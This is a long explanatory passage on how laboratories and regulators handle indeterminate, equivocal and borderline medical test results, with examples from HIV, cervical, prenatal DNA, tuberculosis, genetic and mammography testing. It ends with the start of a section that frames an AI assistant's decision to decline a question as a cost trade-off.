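Reflex testing also takes a decision away from the patient. In its 2025 technical standard, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) compares two ways to follow up an early screening test for Down syndrome. With recall, patients at higher risk return for counselling and can choose a DNA test, an invasive diagnostic test or no further testing. With reflex testing, the laboratory stores a second tube of blood from the start, tests its DNA only if the first result shows an increased risk, and sends a single report. Both methods found about the same share of affected pregnancies at similar cost. But recall gave about 100 times as many patients an initial positive result and led to about 20 times as many offers of invasive testing, and some recalled patients never returned.

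People who agree to a first HIV test are unlikely to object to an automatic follow-up RNA test. In pregnancy, some people would rather decide at each stage, so a laboratory that offers reflex testing has to explain the whole sequence before it takes blood.

### Cervical cells "of undetermined significance"

The cervical smear is probably the best-known example of reflex testing. When cells look abnormal, but not abnormal enough to report as a precancerous change, the laboratory reports "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance", or ASC-US. If the sample is in liquid, the laboratory can test the remainder for the types of human papillomavirus (HPV) that cause almost all cervical cancer, so the patient doesn't need a new appointment.

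In ALTS, a US trial of about 3,500 women with ASC-US, an HPV test worked better than the more obvious response of repeating the smear. In the first results for this group, published in 2001, one HPV test identified 96% of the women with severe precancer or cancer and would have sent 56% of all the women for *colposcopy*, in which a doctor examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument. One repeat smear identified 85% and would have sent 59%. A second smear again involves the difficulty of judging slightly abnormal cells by eye, whereas the HPV test looks for the cause.

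The next step then depends on risk. The 2020 guidelines from the American Society for Colposcopy and Cervical Pathology recommend colposcopy when the chance of severe precancer or cancer is at least 4%. A patient with ASC-US and a positive HPV test has a risk just over 4%, so she has a colposcopy. If she had a negative HPV test within the past five years, her risk is about 2%, and she returns in a year. If her current HPV test is negative, her immediate risk is below 0.1%, and she returns in three years. Two women with the same smear result can therefore get different advice, for the same reason that one likelihood ratio leads to different probabilities in people with different priors.

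Pathologists use a separate category, ASC-H, for atypical cells when they can't rule out a high-grade change. Patients with this result go to colposcopy whatever the HPV test shows. Laboratories divide uncertain smears into two categories so that the more worrying ones don't get the same slow follow-up as the rest.

### Prenatal DNA screening: a failure that carries information

From about the tenth week of pregnancy, a laboratory can use fragments of placental DNA in the mother's blood to estimate the risk of a *trisomy*, an extra copy of a chromosome. Trisomy 21 causes Down syndrome, and trisomies 13 and 18 cause more severe disorders. If the laboratory runs the test but gets no reportable result, it reports a *no-call*. According to *Implementation of circulating cell-free DNA screening for fetal aneuploidies*, a 2025 review, 1% to 5% of tests end in a no-call.

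A no-call, where prenatal screening gives no result, usually happens because too little of the DNA in the mother's blood sample comes from the placenta. This share is called the *fetal fraction*. A no-call can also happen because the software can't interpret the DNA pattern. The underlying cause may be harmless, such as a sample taken too early, or serious, such as the death of a twin or cancer in the mother. *ACMG releases updated position statement on noninvasive prenatal screening* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics' position that laboratories should state the reason for a no-call and give the fetal fraction.

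The largest study here with confirmed outcomes suggests that a no-call carries information about the pregnancy. In *Obstetrical, perinatal, and genetic outcomes associated with nonreportable prenatal cell-free DNA screening*, Norton, MacPherson and colleagues followed 17,851 pregnancies at 21 centres in the United States, Europe and Australia, and confirmed each baby's or fetus's chromosomes with a genetic test. The first sample gave no result in 602 of them (3.4%). Of the 427 women who gave a second sample, 315 (74%) got a result and 112 got another no-call.

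| Outcome | Result from first sample | No result from first sample | No result from either sample | Result only from second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trisomy 13, 18 or 21 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Birth before 34 weeks | 1.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Pre-eclampsia | 3.9% | 9.4% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| Any major complication | 16.6% | 25.8% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Live birth | 98.8% | 94.8% | 90.2% | 99.4% |

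The second column includes everyone whose first sample failed, whatever happened next. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. "Any major complication" means pre-eclampsia, stillbirth, birth before 37 weeks or an unusually small baby. The three rows on complications exclude pregnancies with a trisomy, early losses and terminations, so trisomies don't explain the higher rates in those rows.

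The same counts give the likelihood ratio of a no-call. No-calls occurred in 10 of the 133 pregnancies with a trisomy (7.5%) and in 592 of the 17,718 without one (3.3%), a ratio of about 2.3. For Down syndrome alone, the ratio is about 0.9, because only 3 of 100 affected pregnancies had a no-call. For trisomy 13, it is about 10, because 5 of 15 did. A no-call therefore barely changes the probability of Down syndrome, the condition that many parents have in mind, but makes trisomy 13 considerably more likely. The true ratio for trisomy 13 could be well below or above 10, though, because the estimate is based on only five no-calls.

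Much of the link with pre-eclampsia comes from the women's own health. Those with a no-call were heavier on average and more often had chronic high blood pressure, and both raise the risk of pre-eclampsia. The odds of pre-eclampsia were 2.6 times as high after a first no-call, but only 1.4 times as high after adjustment for weight, blood pressure and the timing of the test. Norton and colleagues received funding from Natera, which makes the test, but a university centre matched and analysed the results independently, and the main finding seems unlikely to help Natera sell tests.

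A second sample doesn't completely remove the concern. Of the 315 women who got a result from it, 310 had a "low risk" report, and one of those pregnancies had trisomy 18. Six of the ten affected pregnancies were among the 175 women who never gave a second sample. Some of these women may have gone straight to a diagnostic test because a scan had already worried their doctor.

Laboratories also affect how many no-calls they produce. Natera later changed its software, and when Norton and colleagues reran the data, the no-call rate fell from 3.4% to 1.4%. The 28 women with two no-calls under the new software had an even higher rate of complications, 43%, perhaps because the change had removed mostly technical failures, leaving a larger share related to the pregnancy. *Maternal Characteristics, First-Trimester Biomarkers and Cell-Free DNA Fetal Fraction* (2026), a study of 1,162 pregnancies at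 one centre, notes that some laboratories report a result even when the fetal fraction is below 4%. The same blood can therefore give a no-call at one laboratory and a result at another.

The advice on what to do next is less settled than for HIV. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine (SMFM), which represents US specialists in high-risk pregnancy, updated its guidance in 2025. The update, *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #74* (Rink, Dugoff and Kuller, 2025), covers inconclusive results, but none of its eight formal recommendations is about a failed test. *A Brief Guide to SMFM’s Updated Prenatal Genetic Screening Recommendations* (Rink and Staat) advises doctors to offer an ultrasound scan, genetic counselling and possibly a more detailed test. SMFM's patient leaflet, *Cell-Free DNA Screening* (November 2025), lists three options: the same test again, a different DNA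 screening test, or a diagnostic test straight away. It also informs patients that a chromosome condition in the fetus is one possible cause of the failure.

German guidelines recommend repeating the test after two weeks, according to *First-Trimester Ultrasound*, a comparison of national guidelines. A repeat is cheap and often works. *Neonatal cytogenetic validation demonstrates high accuracy of single-nucleotide polymorphism-based non-invasive prenatal testing* (2026) covers 4,466 tests and reports that 89% of second samples gave a result. But each repeat takes time. Placental biopsy, which can diagnose a trisomy, is available from 11 weeks, and amniocentesis, which samples the fluid around the fetus, is available from 15 or 16. At a Dublin hospital, half of the women had their first sample by about 10 weeks, which leaves time for a second (Daly, Bligh and colleagues, *Weighing the Options*,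 2025). In Norton and colleagues' study, the women with a no-call were already at 14 weeks on average, so waiting two more weeks, plus the laboratory's processing time, mattered more.

### Tuberculosis: a failed control or a borderline value

The nurse with the "indeterminate" tuberculosis test needs different follow-up from a colleague whose result fell near the cut-off, though both may hear that their test was unclear. Laboratories report a QuantiFERON test as "indeterminate" if the negative control reacts too strongly (above 8 units), or if the positive control reacts too weakly (below 0.5 units) and the tuberculosis tubes are negative.

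The usual next step is a new blood sample, which often gives a clear answer, or a skin test. If the second sample also gives an indeterminate result, the doctor has to weigh the nurse's exposure, symptoms and risk factors. A chest X-ray can help rule out active disease, but it can't show whether a healthy person carries the bacterium.

QuantiFERON has a single cut-off, so laboratories report a value of 0.36 units, just above it, as "positive" and a value of 0.34 as "negative". Only the number shows that these results are close to the cut-off, so in 2010 the CDC recommended that laboratories report it along with the interpretation. The T-SPOT test can give a borderline result, for which the manufacturer recommends collecting a new specimen. This makes the uncertainty harder to overlook than with QuantiFERON, where a doctor has to read the number and know how much it varies from one sample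 to the next.

In 2019, the CDC and tuberculosis control officials partly solved the problem for US health workers by changing the rule for a positive result. A health worker who tests positive but has no symptoms and a low risk of infection should have a second test, and counts as infected only if both are positive. This spares many people near the cut-off months of unnecessary treatment. It doesn't help someone just below the cut-off, because a negative result doesn't lead to a second test.

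These repeat tests have no fixed deadline like the one pregnancy sets. The date that matters for the nurse is the day she is supposed to start work.

### Genetic variants that stay uncertain

A genetic test often finds a *variant*, a difference from the usual DNA sequence, in a gene that can cause disease. Most variants are harmless. If the evidence doesn't show whether a variant is harmful, the laboratory reports it as a "variant of uncertain significance", or VUS. In a 2023 survey of 19 North American laboratories, about a third of tests covering a panel of genes were inconclusive because of such variants.

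Laboratories classify variants using rules that ACMG and the Association for Molecular Pathology issued in 2015. They now often apply these rules by adding points for evidence that a variant causes disease and subtracting points for evidence that it doesn't. The points and classes below come from teaching slides by the Mayo Foundation (2026). ACGS (2024), the guidelines for British laboratories, also sets point values. The probabilities are calculated from the statistical model behind the points, in which every variant starts with a 10% chance of causing disease and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.1.

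| Points | Class | Probability that the variant causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | Over 99% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90% to 99% |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance | 10% to 81% |
| −5 to −1 | Likely benign | 0.3% to 5% |
| −6 or less | Benign | About 0.1% or less |

Each point thus works like a likelihood ratio of 2.1. A variant with 0 points may have no evidence at all, or strong evidence on both sides that cancels out (+4 and −4). Either way, its probability of causing disease stays at the starting figure of 10%, so the result is uninformative. A variant with 5 points has a probability of 81%, so the result is intermediate and rather alarming. Laboratories report both variants as "of uncertain significance". The starting figure is also a convention, and the true figure may be much lower in a healthy person with no family history of the disease.

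Some laboratories therefore divide the category into subclasses. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, summarises the experience of four large laboratories that do this, and notes that the next version of the rules may adopt subclasses. That version isn't in routine use yet. In March 2026, Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues were still testing a draft (*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*). ClinGen, a US programme that collects evidence on genes and variants, marks its calculator for the draft as unsuitable for clinical use. Subclasses would help the patient with 5 points, whose doctor could look for more evidence first. They might also tempt doctors to treat a "high" VUS as a diagnosis, even though at a probability of 81%, about one in five such variants is harmless.

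No reflex test can settle most of these cases. The laboratory may test relatives to see whether the variant occurs in those with the disease and not in those without it, or check whether it changes how cells process the gene. But families can be small and laboratory experiments can be slow, so often everyone waits for other patients with the same variant. Meanwhile, under the 2015 rules, doctors shouldn't base treatment on a VUS.

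Data from Myriad Genetics, a company that tests for inherited cancer risk, show most clearly how long the wait lasts. A 2018 paper in *JAMA* covers about 1.45 million people whom the company tested between 2006 and 2016. The company reclassified 2,048 of 26,670 different uncertain variants (7.7%), about 91% of them to benign or likely benign and 9% to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The share rises to about a quarter when every report of an uncertain variant is counted, because evidence accumulates faster for common variants, and patients with a rare variant wait the longest.

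Only 178 of the 26,670 variants (0.7%) were reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in those years, which supports the usual advice not to act on a VUS. Most of the others were still uncertain at the end, so the low rate doesn't show that they are harmless.

When a variant changes class, someone has to tell the patient. The laboratory often has no way to reach the patient, and the doctor who ordered the test may have moved or retired. In 2019 ACMG called recontact a responsibility shared by the laboratory, the doctor and the patient, but each can easily leave it to the others. One dispute over a variant report has already reached the courts. ACMG (2026) has issued new guidance on how laboratories and clinicians should report and discuss these variants.

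### When the computer has no category for doubt

Even a carefully worded report can lose its meaning before it reaches the doctor. *Charting Reference Intervals and Flagging Abnormal Results* (2021), a notice from ARUP, a large laboratory in Salt Lake City, explains that the laboratory's information system compares a numerical result with a *reference interval*, the range expected in healthy people, and flags it if it is high, low or critical. The system can flag other results as "abnormal", but it can't use the reference interval to distinguish an equivocal result from a positive one. ARUP adds that most other laboratory systems have the same limitation.

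For such tests, ARUP's medical directors often write the interpretation in a comment under the result. This works if the doctor reads the comment. But some of the charting systems ARUP's clients use sort results into "normal" and "abnormal" columns, typically based on whether the result has a flag. An equivocal result is therefore listed with the positives if it is flagged and with the healthy results if it isn't. Either way, the doctor has to find the comment to learn that the result was equivocal.

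ARUP advises against these columns and tells doctors to review every result, flagged or not. Its example is a urine or blood test for opiates. A negative result is good news if the patient shouldn't be taking them, but if a doctor has prescribed them for pain, it may mean that the patient is selling them. The laboratory often doesn't know whether the patient has a prescription, so it can't tell whether to flag a negative result.

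The notice is from 2021, and ARUP or its suppliers may have improved the software since. But any system that sorts results into only two groups, those that need attention and those that don't, will have the same problem. It has to put an equivocal result in one of them, so the careful wording that APHL or a pathologist chose appears only in the report's details.

### Reason, next step, owner and end point

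In the better arrangements, the report gives the reason for the doubt, and the laboratory or a guideline specifies what to do next. They also make one person or organisation responsible for doing it, and they end with the patient getting an answer or a definite plan.

| Test | Reason | Next step | Who acts | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Indeterminate, invalid or pending step | RNA test | Laboratory, or doctor if new blood is necessary | Diagnosis, except in a few cases |
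| Cervical smear | Slightly abnormal cells | HPV test on the same sample | Laboratory, then doctor | Colposcopy or a dated return visit |
| Prenatal DNA | Low fetal fraction or unreadable DNA, if the laboratory states it | Repeat or diagnostic test | Doctor and patient | Diagnostic test, if the patient wants one |
| Tuberculosis | Failed control or borderline value | New blood sample or skin test | Doctor | Clear result or clinical judgment |
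| Genetic variant | Too little evidence, or conflicting evidence | Family studies, if possible | Shared | Often none |

The cervical smear comes closest to having all four. The laboratory already has the sample for the next test, and even a patient who doesn't need colposcopy leaves with a date to return. HIV results are worded just as precisely, but in many hospitals the next test requires a second visit, and Tolan and colleagues' patients were lost at that step. So specifying the next test helps much less if the person responsible for it has to find the patient first.

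Follow-up after a no-call in prenatal screening needs to continue beyond the diagnostic test. A normal result can rule out a trisomy, but Norton and colleagues found more pre-eclampsia and early births after no-calls even when the chromosomes were normal. The no-call therefore remains a reason to watch these pregnancies more closely.

A variant of uncertain significance is reported with a reason and sometimes a next step, but usually no end point, which makes it more serious that nobody is responsible for following it up. Someone may notice a missed colposcopy appointment within weeks, but if nobody reviews a variant for eight years, there is no missed appointment to alert anyone. A laboratory can't promise an answer by a certain date, because the evidence may not exist by then. It could, however, set a date for reviewing the variant and record who will contact the patient if the classification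 has changed.

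## What do regulators require when a test gives no clear answer?

Professional bodies wrote most of the report wording and follow-up steps described so far, mostly as advice. In the United States, the binding rules come mainly from two federal agencies. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the rules for laboratories, and the FDA regulates mammography (breast X-rays). The laboratory rules leave most decisions about indeterminate results to the laboratory or the test's manufacturer. The mammography rules prescribe the wording, require a reason and, in one case, set a deadline.

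### What a laboratory report must contain

The laboratory rules implement the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The current text is in *Laboratory Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A test report must identify the patient, the laboratory, the date and the test. It must give the result and, if applicable, the units or an interpretation. If the specimen didn't meet the laboratory's criteria, for example because it had clotted or leaked, the report must also describe the specimen's condition and what the laboratory did with it.

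Other duties apply only in certain situations:

- If a result indicates an immediate threat to life, or reaches a "panic" or "alert" value, the laboratory must immediately alert whoever ordered the test.
- If a result will be late, the laboratory must consider how urgent the test is and decide whether to tell anyone about the delay.
- If the laboratory finds an error in a report, it must promptly notify the person who ordered the test, send a corrected report and keep both versions.

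An indeterminate result will rarely require an immediate alert. Even a possible new HIV infection doesn't threaten anyone's life within hours. The laboratory can send the report in the ordinary way unless it has put such a result on its own list of alert values.

CLIA has no general category for indeterminate results. It defines reflex testing and confirmatory testing, but not "indeterminate", "equivocal" or "borderline", and its rules on running tests and writing reports don't require such a category. The FDA's advice on equivocal results doesn't add that requirement, because it is nonbinding and concerns companies' accuracy studies. CLIA's definition of reflex testing doesn't oblige laboratories to do any, because each laboratory sets its own procedures for it.

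The manufacturer usually decides whether a test has an indeterminate category. eCFR's *Analytic Systems* requires a laboratory to follow the manufacturer's instructions when it runs a test and to keep a written manual that covers how to interpret the results and the test's limitations. QIAGEN's instructions include an "indeterminate" category but no borderline zone, so the nurse's laboratory reports results the same way. A laboratory can modify a test, but it must establish the modified version's accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity before it reports any patient's result. Few laboratories are likely to do that just to add a borderline zone.

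CLIA has weaker requirements for explaining why a test gave no clear answer. The nurse's blood may have arrived in good condition, and the control may have failed only during the test. In that case, the duty to describe unacceptable specimens may not apply, and the laboratory could probably report "indeterminate" without mentioning the control. Similarly, with a prenatal no-call, a laboratory has to report too little placental DNA if it treats this as a defect in the specimen, but the duty is less clear if it treats it as an outcome of the test. ACMG's request that laboratories give both the reason and the fetal fraction therefore goes beyond what CLIA clearly requires.

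Under the rules, a laboratory that sends a specimen to another laboratory must not revise the results it gets back, or any information directly related to their interpretation. A hospital laboratory that combines several HIV results in one report, as APHL encourages, therefore can't change another laboratory's "inconclusive" to "negative".

These reporting rules apply only to *nonwaived* tests. The government has waived most CLIA requirements for many simple tests, such as the rapid throat swabs that doctors use in their offices. If the control line on one of these tests fails to appear, CLIA's reporting rules don't require the office to record why.

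A single legal category for indeterminate results might not help patients much. It would put a failed control, a borderline value and a genetic variant with conflicting evidence under one label, although each needs different follow-up. A general duty to say why a result is indeterminate would be more useful, and laboratories could meet it without changing their existing categories.

### Stricter rules for cervical smears

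CLIA is far more detailed about *cytology*, the examination of cells under a microscope, where the result depends heavily on one person's judgment. The cytology rules name uncertain categories, including ASC-US and ASC-H, the two kinds of atypical smear.

A specially trained technologist usually examines a cervical smear first. What happens next depends on that first reading:

| First reading | Second examination that CLIA requires |
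|---|---|
| Negative | At least 10% of cases, before the laboratory reports them |
| Reactive changes, ASC-US, ASC-H or anything worse | Every slide, by a technical supervisor |
| Unsatisfactory | None specified |

The technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, must also sign the report on every slide in the second row. If that person isn't available, another qualified supervisor must re-examine the slide, according to CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), the agency's guide for its inspectors. The 10% of negative slides must include both a random selection and some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

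An uncertain reading of a smear therefore always gets a second opinion before it reaches the patient, while most negative readings don't. This makes sense for avoiding needless follow-up, because the supervisor can downgrade a slide that worried the technologist. It does less to catch missed cancers, since up to 90% of negative slides are examined only once. A workload limit gives some protection. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and those 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of just under five minutes each.

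A laboratory must report an unsatisfactory slide as unsatisfactory. CMS adds that the laboratory should not report such a slide as negative or normal. A patient who is told that an unreadable smear was negative may not return for years, even though they need another smear soon. CMS also tells inspectors to ask what criteria the laboratory uses to call a slide unsatisfactory, such as too few cells or too much blood. It rejects reports that give only a number from the old Papanicolaou scale. The laboratory has to describe its findings in words and define each category, so that two employees use "atypical" in the same way.

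Every year, the laboratory must count its cases by diagnosis, including the unsatisfactory ones. It must also compare each examiner's results with the laboratory's overall figures and document the reasons for any deviation. This comparison helps reveal examiners who use indeterminate categories too often. A technologist who calls every difficult slide "atypical" will miss few cancers but send many healthy women for more tests. However, the rules set no maximum share of atypical or unsatisfactory slides. They also don't require the laboratory to publish its figures, so a doctor choosing between two laboratories may never see them.

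CMS's guide also recommends analysing more cells when a chromosome test is ambiguous. A laboratory normally counts the chromosomes in at least 20 blood cells, or 15 cells from amniotic fluid. If it finds a single cell with an extra chromosome, or suspects that only some of the patient's cells have one, CMS recommends analysing at least 50. The additional cells can help show whether the abnormal cell arose by accident in the culture. Inspectors may also ask whether the laboratory records how often its cultures fail.

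None of these cytology rules requires an HPV test after an ASC-US result or a colposcopy after an ASC-H result. Professional guidelines recommend those steps. The law requires a qualified person to take responsibility for an "atypical" result, but leaves the follow-up to the patient's doctor.

### Mammograms that need more work

The FDA's rules for mammography, in eCFR's *Quality standards*, come closer to combining a reason, a next step and a responsible person. The physician who interprets the images must choose an assessment for each examination from a fixed list. The main ones are "Negative", "Benign", "Probably Benign", "Suspicious" and "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy". Two others are for cancers already confirmed by biopsy and for images taken to check a marker's position.

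"Probably Benign" and "Suspicious" are much like intermediate results. The physician has read the images and reached a conclusion, but it doesn't settle the diagnosis. When no conclusion is possible yet, the physician has to use one of two "Incomplete" assessments:

| | "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation" | "Incomplete: Need prior mammograms for comparison" |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | The patient needs more images first | The physician should compare older images first |
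| Reason in the report | Required | Required |
| Deadline for a follow-up report | None | 30 days after the first report |

Until September 2024, the regulations included only the first of these, although since 2003 the FDA had also allowed a combined version that mentioned "additional imaging evaluation and/or prior mammograms". FDA's *Mammography Quality Standards Act* (2023), the rule that introduced the separate statements, explains that some mammograms need comparison with earlier ones and others need new images. The distinction helps patients, who may have to request old images from another clinic in one case and make a new appointment in the other. The FDA let facilities keep using the combined statement, but later encouraged them to use the separate ones.

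The FDA also rejected commenters' requests for assessments such as "Normal with technical limitation", for patients who can't hold still or follow instructions. It wanted the assessment to give only the physician's conclusion, with any limitations elsewhere in the report. Radiologists may add subcategories for low, moderate and high suspicion, but they can't replace "Suspicious" with them. The debate over these subcategories resembles the one over dividing uncertain genetic variants into subclasses. The FDA's compromise is sensible because doctors get the extra detail and the official word means the same at every facility.

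The report must also recommend next steps, if any, to the patient's doctor or other healthcare provider. It must answer the provider's clinical questions as far as possible and arrive within 30 days of the examination.

The patient gets a separate letter in plain language, also within 30 days. For the two most worrying assessments, "Suspicious" and "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy", both the letter and the report are due within seven days of the final interpretation. The 30-day limit still applies to "Incomplete" assessments, although some of the women who need more images will turn out to have cancer. According to FDA answers reported by the American College of Radiology (ACR), the facility can cover both examinations in one letter if the additional images are ready within 30 days of the first examination, but otherwise it has to send two.

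The patient's letter can be less helpful than the provider's report. It must summarise the report but can omit the assessment category. The FDA also turned down a request to require "a clear plan of management" in the letter, saying that the patient and provider should develop the plan together. That is a fair reason to keep a treatment plan out of a form letter, but a weaker reason to omit the next step after an "Incomplete" result, which is usually another appointment or a request for old images. Many facilities probably mention the next step anyway, but the rule guarantees the recommendation only to the provider.

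Patients who don't name a provider receive the full report as well as the letter, so they get the recommendations, though in medical language. A facility that accepts patients without a provider must also have a system for referring them to one "when clinically indicated". Under the rule, this includes patients whose result is "Probably Benign", "Suspicious" or "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy", but "Incomplete" isn't listed.

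This omission seems to conflict with the FDA's reasoning. The agency said referral is appropriate when the findings call for more imaging or treatment sooner than the next routine screening, which is true of anyone who needs additional images now. The list is only a minimum, so a facility can refer these patients too, and may well have to if a referral is clinically indicated. But a facility that refers only the patients the list covers would refer a woman whose result is probably harmless and not one whose result is still unknown.

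### The 30-day limit and Alternative Standard 25

Suppose a woman moves to a new city and has a mammogram there on 1 March. The radiologist sees a small dense area. If it has looked the same for ten years, it is probably harmless, but if it is new, it needs attention. The facility has until 31 March to report "Incomplete: Need prior mammograms for comparison". Her old clinic must send the images within 15 days of receiving a request. If the facility sends its first report on 31 March, the follow-up report is due by 30 April, even if the old images have not arrived.

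Under the 2023 rule, that second report had to give one of the five main assessments, from "Negative" to "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy". One commenter objected that the 30-day limit might be too short for patients to get their old mammograms. Another pointed out that the two periods add up to 60 days, during which a patient's insurance or doctor may change. The FDA replied that both periods are maximums and that facilities can set shorter ones.

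One commenter feared that the new category would lead to more mammograms receiving a late final assessment, or none. The FDA answered that the category requires the facility to issue a final assessment within 30 days of the first report, and that nobody had raised concerns about timing since the agency approved the combined statement in 2003. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because a patient who never receives a final assessment may not know that she should have had one.

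The deadline also helps explain why the category covers only old mammograms. Some commenters wanted it to include other images, such as breast ultrasounds, but the FDA refused, partly because the centres that hold those images don't have to release them within the mammography deadlines. It would have been unreasonable to hold a facility to a deadline that depended on images another centre had no duty to send in time.

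The rule guaranteeing a final assessment took effect on 10 September 2024, but on 29 October the FDA approved an alternative, *MQSA Alternative Standard #25* (2024), that any facility may use and that has no expiry date. Under this alternative, the second report can also be "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation", and there is no deadline for a follow-up report after that assessment. The woman in the example could therefore receive an "Incomplete" result in March and another in April, with no deadline for a final one.

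The FDA's notice gives no reasons for the change, but there is a good case for it. If the old images never arrive, the radiologist still doesn't know whether the dense area is new. The original rule made the radiologist choose one of five conclusions, even if the images supported none of them. "Benign" could falsely reassure the patient, and "Suspicious" could lead to a biopsy that a few more images would have made unnecessary. The original rule was also inconsistent, because a radiologist who asked for more images at the start faced no deadline, while one who first tried to find the old mammograms lost that option 30 days later. Comparison with old mammograms is worth trying first, since the FDA cites evidence that comparing two or more reduces unnecessary recalls and finds more cancers.

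The argument against the change is that it removes the protection the FDA had relied on a year and a half earlier. A facility can now meet every deadline without giving the patient an answer. The required quality audit may not reveal this, because it follows up "positive" mammograms, which the FDA defines as those with one of the two most worrying assessments. A woman who never returns for additional images isn't in that group.

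The FDA was probably right to allow the second "Incomplete" result but wrong to leave it open-ended. It could require the facility to offer an appointment within a fixed time and to contact the patient again if she doesn't come, since the facility controls both steps. It can't require a final assessment by a certain date, because a radiologist can't interpret images that the patient hasn't had taken.

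### International and European rules

The 2022 version of ISO 15189, an international standard for medical laboratories, has a clause on *measurement uncertainty*, the range within which the true value probably lies. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, reprints and explains the clause in *Measurement Uncertainty Guide* (Gulati and Becker, 2026). According to the guide, a laboratory has to estimate this uncertainty where it is relevant, compare it with a performance target and review it regularly. If an estimate isn't possible or relevant, the laboratory has to document why.

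The simplest method is to measure the same control material many times. In the guide's example, a laboratory measured potassium 105 times over six months. The average was 4.69 mmol/L, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.96 gives a range of about 0.61 on either side, which should include 95% of results. A reading of 4.69 therefore means the true value is probably between 4.08 and 5.30. Gulati and Becker recommend about 100 measurements, because a short series misses the variation caused by new batches of chemicals or machine maintenance.

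Another example in the guide shows why this matters near a cut-off. A patient has a fasting blood glucose of 124 mg/dL, and the laboratory is 95% confident that the true value is between 118 and 130. The result is below the usual diabetes cut-off of 126, but the range extends above it. The range should probably be wider, because the guide gives a standard deviation of about 5% of the result, or roughly 6 mg/dL, which implies a 95% range of about 112 to 136.

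The clause also requires laboratories to estimate the uncertainty of tests that turn a measurement into a positive or negative result, using representative positive and negative samples. QuantiFERON is such a test, so a laboratory that follows ISO 15189 should know how much results near the cut-off can vary.

The standard requires laboratories to provide this information on request, but Gulati and Becker confirm that it need not appear with every result. When someone does ask, the laboratory also has to consider other sources of variation, such as day-to-day changes in the patient's body. These changes and the way staff collect the sample often affect the result more than the machine does. According to Gulati and Becker, other laboratory staff can explain that a result is borderline, but only the laboratory director or a qualified designee should advise on what it means for the patient's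 care.

Providing the range only on request avoids filling every report with information most doctors don't need. But a doctor who doesn't realise a result is borderline won't think to ask. A laboratory could solve this by adding the range only when it includes the cut-off, which the clause permits but doesn't require.

The European Union's Regulation 2017/746 on diagnostic tests deals mainly with test manufacturers and much less with how laboratories word their reports. As adopted in 2017, it requires the manufacturer's instructions to explain how to interpret the results and, where relevant, whether to consider a confirmatory test. Manufacturers must also document the test's performance, including its cut-off and, where applicable, its likelihood ratio. A hospital laboratory that makes its own tests must comply with ISO 15189 or the equivalent national rules.

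For tests that people use at home, the EU regulation requires the instructions to advise the user on what to do after a positive, negative or indeterminate result. This duty to provide a next step is broader than anything in CLIA's reporting rules, and it applies where the user has no professional to ask. The advice may be no more than "see your doctor", so its value depends on how specific the manufacturer makes it.

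### Where the laboratory's duty ends

In 2015 guidance, CMS told its inspectors that a laboratory's CLIA responsibility ends when the authorized person and anyone else responsible for using the result have received it. The *authorized person* is someone whom state law allows to order tests or receive results, usually the patient's doctor. Until they have all received the result, the laboratory must make sure that its systems transmit it accurately and on time. A patient can ask for a copy, but CLIA doesn't require the laboratory to send one unprompted, whereas a mammography facility must.

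A laboratory can therefore comply fully with CLIA even if nobody acts on an indeterminate result. When Tolan and colleagues' patients in Boston did not get an RNA test after an inconclusive HIV result, the laboratory had met its reporting duty as soon as the doctor had the report. It would also have met that duty if the doctor's software had listed an equivocal result among the normal ones, because CLIA's reporting rules require the laboratory to deliver its interpretation intact but don't cover how prominently the doctor's screen displays it.

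Some duties continue after a laboratory delivers a report. The eCFR requires the laboratory to issue a corrected report whenever it discovers an error, with no time limit. Laboratories must also tell their clients about changes in testing that affect the interpretation of results. In cytology, when a patient has a high-grade change or cancer, the laboratory must look for past mistakes by reviewing her negative smears from the previous five years, if it still has them. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue an amended report.

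None of these duties covers a reclassified genetic variant well. The original report of "uncertain significance" was correct at the time, so there is no error to correct. The duty to pass on changes that affect interpretation might apply, but it seems aimed at changes in the test rather than new evidence about one patient's variant. The rules therefore don't settle who has to recontact the patient.

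There are good reasons for the laboratory's duty to end once it delivers the result to the doctor. Laboratory staff have usually never met the patient and often don't know about symptoms, medication or earlier results. The doctor knows these things and can judge whether an unclear result needs a repeat test tomorrow or none at all. If both had to contact the patient, they might give conflicting advice, or each might assume that the other had called.

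CLIA's reporting rules work only if someone acts on the result. They require the laboratory to get the result to the right person, but they don't require that person to confirm a plan for follow-up. Negligence law determines whether a doctor who ignores the report is liable for the harm. A modest change would be to require laboratories to record, for each indeterminate result, whether they received a specimen for the recommended next test. They often already have this information, since the repeat specimen would usually come back to them, and a missing one would be a reason to call the doctor.

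## How do AI assistants decide to decline, and how well do they choose?

A laboratory can use the cut-offs in a test's instructions to tell whether a result is indeterminate, but an AI assistant has no such instructions for when to decline. For each question, it has to weigh the risk of a wrong answer against the harm of giving none, and developers have tried several ways to make it do this.

### When declining costs less than answering

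Suppose that a wrong answer does 50 units of harm, a right answer does none, and a decline costs 2 units in delay and inconvenience. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, answering costs 50 × *p* on average, while declining always costs 2. So the assistant should decline when

chance of error × cost of a wrong answer > cost of declining

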